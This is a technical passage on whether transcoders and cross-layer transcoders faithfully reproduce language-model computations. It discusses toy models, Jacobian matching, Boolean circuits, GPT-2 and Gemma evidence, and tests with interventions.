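A feature that writes $(1,1,1)$ scores $1.73-1=0.73$. A feature that writes $(1,0,0)$ scores zero, because $0.58-1$ is negative. Olah calls this measure crude. He also compared each learned feature's outputs over many inputs with those of a library of features that one might expect the transcoder to learn. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, he found one datapoint feature and three ordinary features that had rotated so that they did not respond to $p$. Both methods require knowing the repeated point and the correct features in advance, which is impossible for a real language model.

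### Matching Jacobians

A researcher could look for the datapoint feature without knowing the original layer's true mechanism, because the feature makes the example transcoder's Jacobian at $p$ wrong even though the output there is correct. If the third coordinate of $p$ falls from 1 to 0.9, the original layer's output changes only in that coordinate, to $(1,\,1,\,0.9)$, while the transcoder's output changes to $(0.9,\,0.9,\,0.9)$.

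Olah's remedy was to add the difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss. Computing the full matrices would be very expensive, so he estimated the difference from random vectors $v$:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}-J_{\text{TC}}\rVert_F^2=\mathbb E_v\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v-J_{\text{TC}}\,v\rVert_2^2$$

where the entries of $v$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. This removed the datapoint feature, though the ordinary features for the three coordinates were still slightly rotated.

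A transcoder could satisfy this loss in the wrong way by learning features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they incur little penalty, but their steep slopes improve the Jacobian. The tanh penalty discourages this because it is larger for weak activations than an ordinary penalty on their sum.

An exact match between a transcoder's Jacobian and its MLP's may also be the wrong goal. Suppose an MLP spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other features. Olah expects the MLP's Jacobian to have one large singular value for the active feature and nine small ones for the other features, which a good transcoder should leave out. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a transcoder and its MLP in Gemma 3 4B, but some of the mismatch could be harmless for this reason. Olah asks readers to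 give all the claims in his note low confidence, and the note does not report Jacobian matching on a language model.

### A two-step circuit rewritten in one step

The second toy model comes from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper by Georg Lange and colleagues. They set the weights of a two-layer model by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

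$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a=1$ and $b=-1$, then $e=1$. If the signs are the other way round, $f=1$, and if $a=b$, both are zero. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer has one neuron,

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

which is 1 only if both XORs are true. This is the case for four of the 16 possible inputs. All nine values have their own directions in the residual stream.

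A CLT does not have to follow these two steps. A first-layer feature can respond to a whole combination of inputs, for example through $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$, which is 1 only for $a=1,\ b=-1,\ c=1,\ d=-1$. It can then write $e$ and $g$ to the first layer's output and $i$ to the second layer's output. The CLT penalty described earlier, $\tanh(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert z)$ for each feature, is lower for this solution than for the two-step one.

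Take the constant $c$ in the penalty as 1. A feature that writes a single value of 1 has a penalty of $\tanh(1)=0.76$. One that writes both $e$ and $g$ has a decoder norm of $\sqrt2$ and a penalty of 0.89. If it also writes $i$, the norm is $\sqrt3$ and the penalty is 0.94. The third decoder value therefore costs 0.05, while a separate second-layer feature for $i$ costs 0.76. The table compares three CLTs that all reproduce the original's outputs exactly:

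| CLT | Active features when the answer is true | Penalty when the answer is true | Average active features | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same features as the original neurons | 3 | 2.28 | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| Combination features in the first layer, separate feature for $i$ in the second | 2 | 1.65 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Combination features also write $i$ | 1 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The averages are over all 16 inputs. On eight of them, exactly one XOR is true, and each CLT has one active feature. On the other four inputs with a false answer, no CLT has an active feature. The last CLT needs 12 features instead of five, but the penalty depends only on active features.

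Lange and colleagues trained JumpReLU CLTs with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly but never activated a second-layer feature. The version they analysed in detail had eight live features. Four each responded to one of the input combinations for which the answer is true, and the other four detected that one of the XORs was false. They had standardised the activations before training, so the learned solution differs from the ones in the table and has about two active features on average, but it still skips the second step.

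Per-layer transcoders trained on the same model did recover the second step. The second-layer transcoder read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and was active only when the answer was true.

The researchers acknowledge that such lookup tables may be infeasible with more inputs. For an AND of ten XORs, a one-step lookup table would need 1,024 features to cover the true combinations, while the original design would need only 21 neurons. But a language model's training text contains only a tiny fraction of all possible combinations, so a table that covers the frequent ones might reduce the loss considerably.

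### Signs of skipped steps in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

Lange and colleagues had no known mechanism to compare against, so they could only test predictions of their theory. If CLTs move computation into the features of early layers, those layers should have more active features than later ones. In a CLT for GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers of active features in every layer. The pattern may not hold for all CLTs. Zhuo and colleagues trained one for Qwen3-8B with a different selection rule, and its middle layers had the most active features.

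They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts. Features from all layers contributed about equally to the top prediction with per-layer transcoders, but nearly all the contributions came from the first two layers with an open-source CLT. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because early CLT features can write directly to all later layers and so would make larger direct contributions even if every shortcut were justified.

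The most detailed example is a memorised sequence, the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". The per-layer graph contains features for forms of "sell" and features for present-tense verbs, which together raise the probability of "sell" to nearly 100%. The verb features were active at the expected positions in 11 of 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 control prompts. Steering against the verb features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and a similar intervention worked on an invented licence.

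The researchers found no features in the CLT that correspond to the verb features. In the CLT graph, the features that promote "sell" connect mainly to features in the first two layers that identify tokens or are almost always active. This pattern suggests memorisation alone, whereas the per-layer graph suggests general grammar with some memorisation.

Lange and colleagues concede that the CLT could be right and the intermediate step could be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders. Steering does not settle this, because a feature that writes in a direction favouring present-tense verbs can change the verb form whether or not the original model computes that feature on the way to "sell". Lange also mentions that CLTs fail on memorised sequences, although these should be the easiest case for a lookup table. The team could not explain this finding.

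Shabalin and Piotrowski found another possible sign of the problem in open-source CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They regard this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But the correlations could also arise if the original model builds one feature with neurons in several layers, because the CLT feature for it should then write to several layers and need not closely match any one neuron.

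### Unfamiliar inputs

One response to the Boolean result is that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. A reader suggested testing the CLT on values other than +1 and −1. Lange agreed that such tests are useful but argued that faithfulness is a stronger requirement, because two models could multiply any numbers correctly by different methods.

*How far can observation take us* calls a part of a model observationally faithful over a set of inputs if it produces the same output as the full model on every input in that set. A variant of the Boolean shortcut shows why the choice of set matters. In this variant, the first layer has the correct features for $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, plus four combination features that write only $i$. For all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions, this CLT returns exactly the same five values as the original, without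 a second step. Outside that range, it can fail. For example, with $a=0.25$, $b=-0.25$, $c=1.25$ and $d=-1.25$, the original gives $i=0.5$ and the shortcut gives 0.

Failure on unfamiliar inputs is therefore good evidence against a replacement, but success is only weak evidence that its intermediate steps match the model's. The multiplication example is harmless if a researcher only wants to predict behaviour. But agreement on the answer is not enough to show whether a model carries out the intermediate steps of a calculation.

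Another reader asked whether the shortcut matters, since a single layer could do the whole Boolean task. Lange replied that the toy model has two steps, and a CLT is meant to show how that model solves the task.

### Interventions that miss a skipped step

Intervening on the original model seems to be a better test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that if a replacement misrepresented the computation, it would tend to predict effects that do not appear in the original, so the test is partly independent of the replacement.

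Some shortcuts would still pass an intervention test. In the Boolean model, suppose a researcher suppresses the feature for $a=1,\ b=-1,\ c=1,\ d=-1$, which writes $e$, $g$ and $i$. According to the graph, $i$ should disappear. If the researcher subtracts what the feature writes to both layers, the intervention removes $i$ directly. If they change only the first layer's output, $e$ and $g$ disappear, and the original second layer computes $i=\mathrm{ReLU}(0-1)=0$. Both results agree with the graph, but in the second case $i$ disappears because the second layer computes it from $e$ and $g$, a step that the graph omits.

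To catch the error, the researcher has to intervene between the layers. If they remove only $e$ from the stream after the first layer, the original model computes $i=\mathrm{ReLU}(0+1-1)=0$, but the shortcut still writes $i=1$. Lange and colleagues recommend this kind of test for deciding whether several layers strengthen the same feature or perform successive steps. The test is easy in their toy model because every value has its own direction. In a language model, the researcher must first know which intermediate value to remove, and the CLT does not show the values it has skipped.

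### Whether per-layer transcoders avoid the problem

A per-layer transcoder cannot skip a layer, because it has to predict each MLP's output from that MLP's actual input. Olah argues that this limits how far it can depart from the original mechanism. He gives the analogy of two sorting algorithms, which are probably the same if they must have the same memory contents after every step. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is less constrained, because its early features can predict outputs that the original model computes only after many more nonlinear steps.

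But in the absolute-value model, even a single-layer transcoder has the wrong mechanism. A per-layer transcoder can combine several computations within a layer even if it cannot combine several layers.

A layer trained to imitate a real MLP's output can also do so with different neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new gated MLP to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B, with the same architecture and number of neurons. Its FVU was 0.023, but only 73% of the original neurons had a close match in the new MLP at a similarity threshold of 0.7, and 52% did at 0.9. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse MLPs, which has 8,192. The error was 0.078, and each dense neuron typically mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. Neither experiment used a sparsity penalty, so the penalty is not the only reason a replacement's units may differ from the original's.

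Lange and colleagues propose several changes to CLTs. One is to limit each feature to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training. Another, which they consider the most promising in the short term, is to sum the norms of a feature's decoder vectors instead of taking the norm of the concatenated vectors. For a feature that writes equally strongly to $N$ layers, the result would then be proportional to $N$ rather than $\sqrt N$.

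The effect of this second change depends on where the tanh is applied. If the sum stays inside a single tanh, the penalty for the combination feature in the example rises only from 0.94 to $\tanh(\sqrt2+1)=0.98$, still far below the 1.65 for separate features. Applying the tanh to each decoder vector's norm separately would raise the penalty to 1.65 and remove the advantage. One reader who tried summed norms on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. Lange and colleagues had not yet tested their proposals systematically.

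### Goodfire's greater-than graphs

The greater-than task in GPT-2 small provides a check on a real model. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found neurons that suppress years before the start year and promote later ones. The interpretability company Goodfire later trained a CLT on the same model and analysed the task in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. The CLT had 49,152 features per layer, an L0 of 79 and a token accuracy of 59%.

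The researchers built an attribution graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and selected the features with the largest effects on the ten most likely next tokens. For each possible start year, they then calculated how much each feature raises or lowers the score of every two-digit year. To do this, they summed the vectors that each feature writes to its own and later layers.

The results broadly agreed with the earlier account. Information flowed from the last digits of the start year to the final position, and several important features promoted late years and suppressed early ones. In ordinary text, these features tended to be active just before the larger numbers in a sequence. One even responded to a later date in Roman numerals.

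The individual features matched less well. The feature with the largest effect on "18" suppresses years up to about 12 and promotes later ones, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the start year. It would therefore promote 62 even after 1790. The original neurons depend much more clearly on the start year. Other CLT features are narrow. One affects the prediction only when the start year is between 6 and 14, and another only when it is 11, so they look more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison.

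Some influential features had no clear counterpart in the earlier study. One promotes even years after odd start years and, in ordinary text, also activates before the second half of contrasts such as "pros and cons". Another promotes multiples of five. A third promotes small years over large ones, contrary to what the task requires.

These differences would be expected if the replacement used shortcuts, but they do not prove that it does. Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, while the original study combined many, and averaging over prompts might have removed some of the odd features. The score calculation was designed for ordinary transformers and ignores how later layers respond to a feature, which may be why the scores often did not match the texts that activated the same feature most. The narrow features have a partial precedent in Dunefsky and colleagues' per-layer transcoders,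 whose features for this task also respond to limited ranges of start years.

Olah distinguishes unfaithful replacements from ones that are faithful but needlessly complicated. A set of narrow features might be either a cumbersome description of the right comparison or a different mechanism. Goodfire did not use interventions to test which, so the replication shows that a CLT can find relevant features for a known task, but not that it recovers the known circuit.

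### Attention replacements

The incentive to learn datapoint features should also exist in attention replacements. Lorsa and multitoken transcoders learn to match a layer's output with few active units, so a unit that covers a frequent passage on its own can leave more of those active slots for other units. In Lorsa, a single head could write the combined output of several functions that usually occur together in that passage. Neither toy model contains attention, and Lange and colleagues note that attention layers may fail in different ways.

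Lorsa replaces one layer at a time, so it cannot skip layers as a CLT does. Researchers have suggested cross-layer versions of Lorsa and multitoken transcoders, which could skip them. Induction would be a natural test because it takes two steps, performed by heads in different layers. A cross-layer replacement might instead learn an early unit that attends from "Harry" to "Potter" and writes the prediction for the later layer, and it could do the same for other common names. Invented names would reveal this shortcut, since the original model could still complete them and the replacement could not.

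Jacobian matching could in principle be extended to attention, but the output at one position depends on all the earlier positions, through the values that heads move and the attention weights. A replacement with frozen attention patterns would match only the dependence through the values. None of these studies applied Jacobian matching to an attention layer or trained Lorsa on a toy model with a known attention mechanism.
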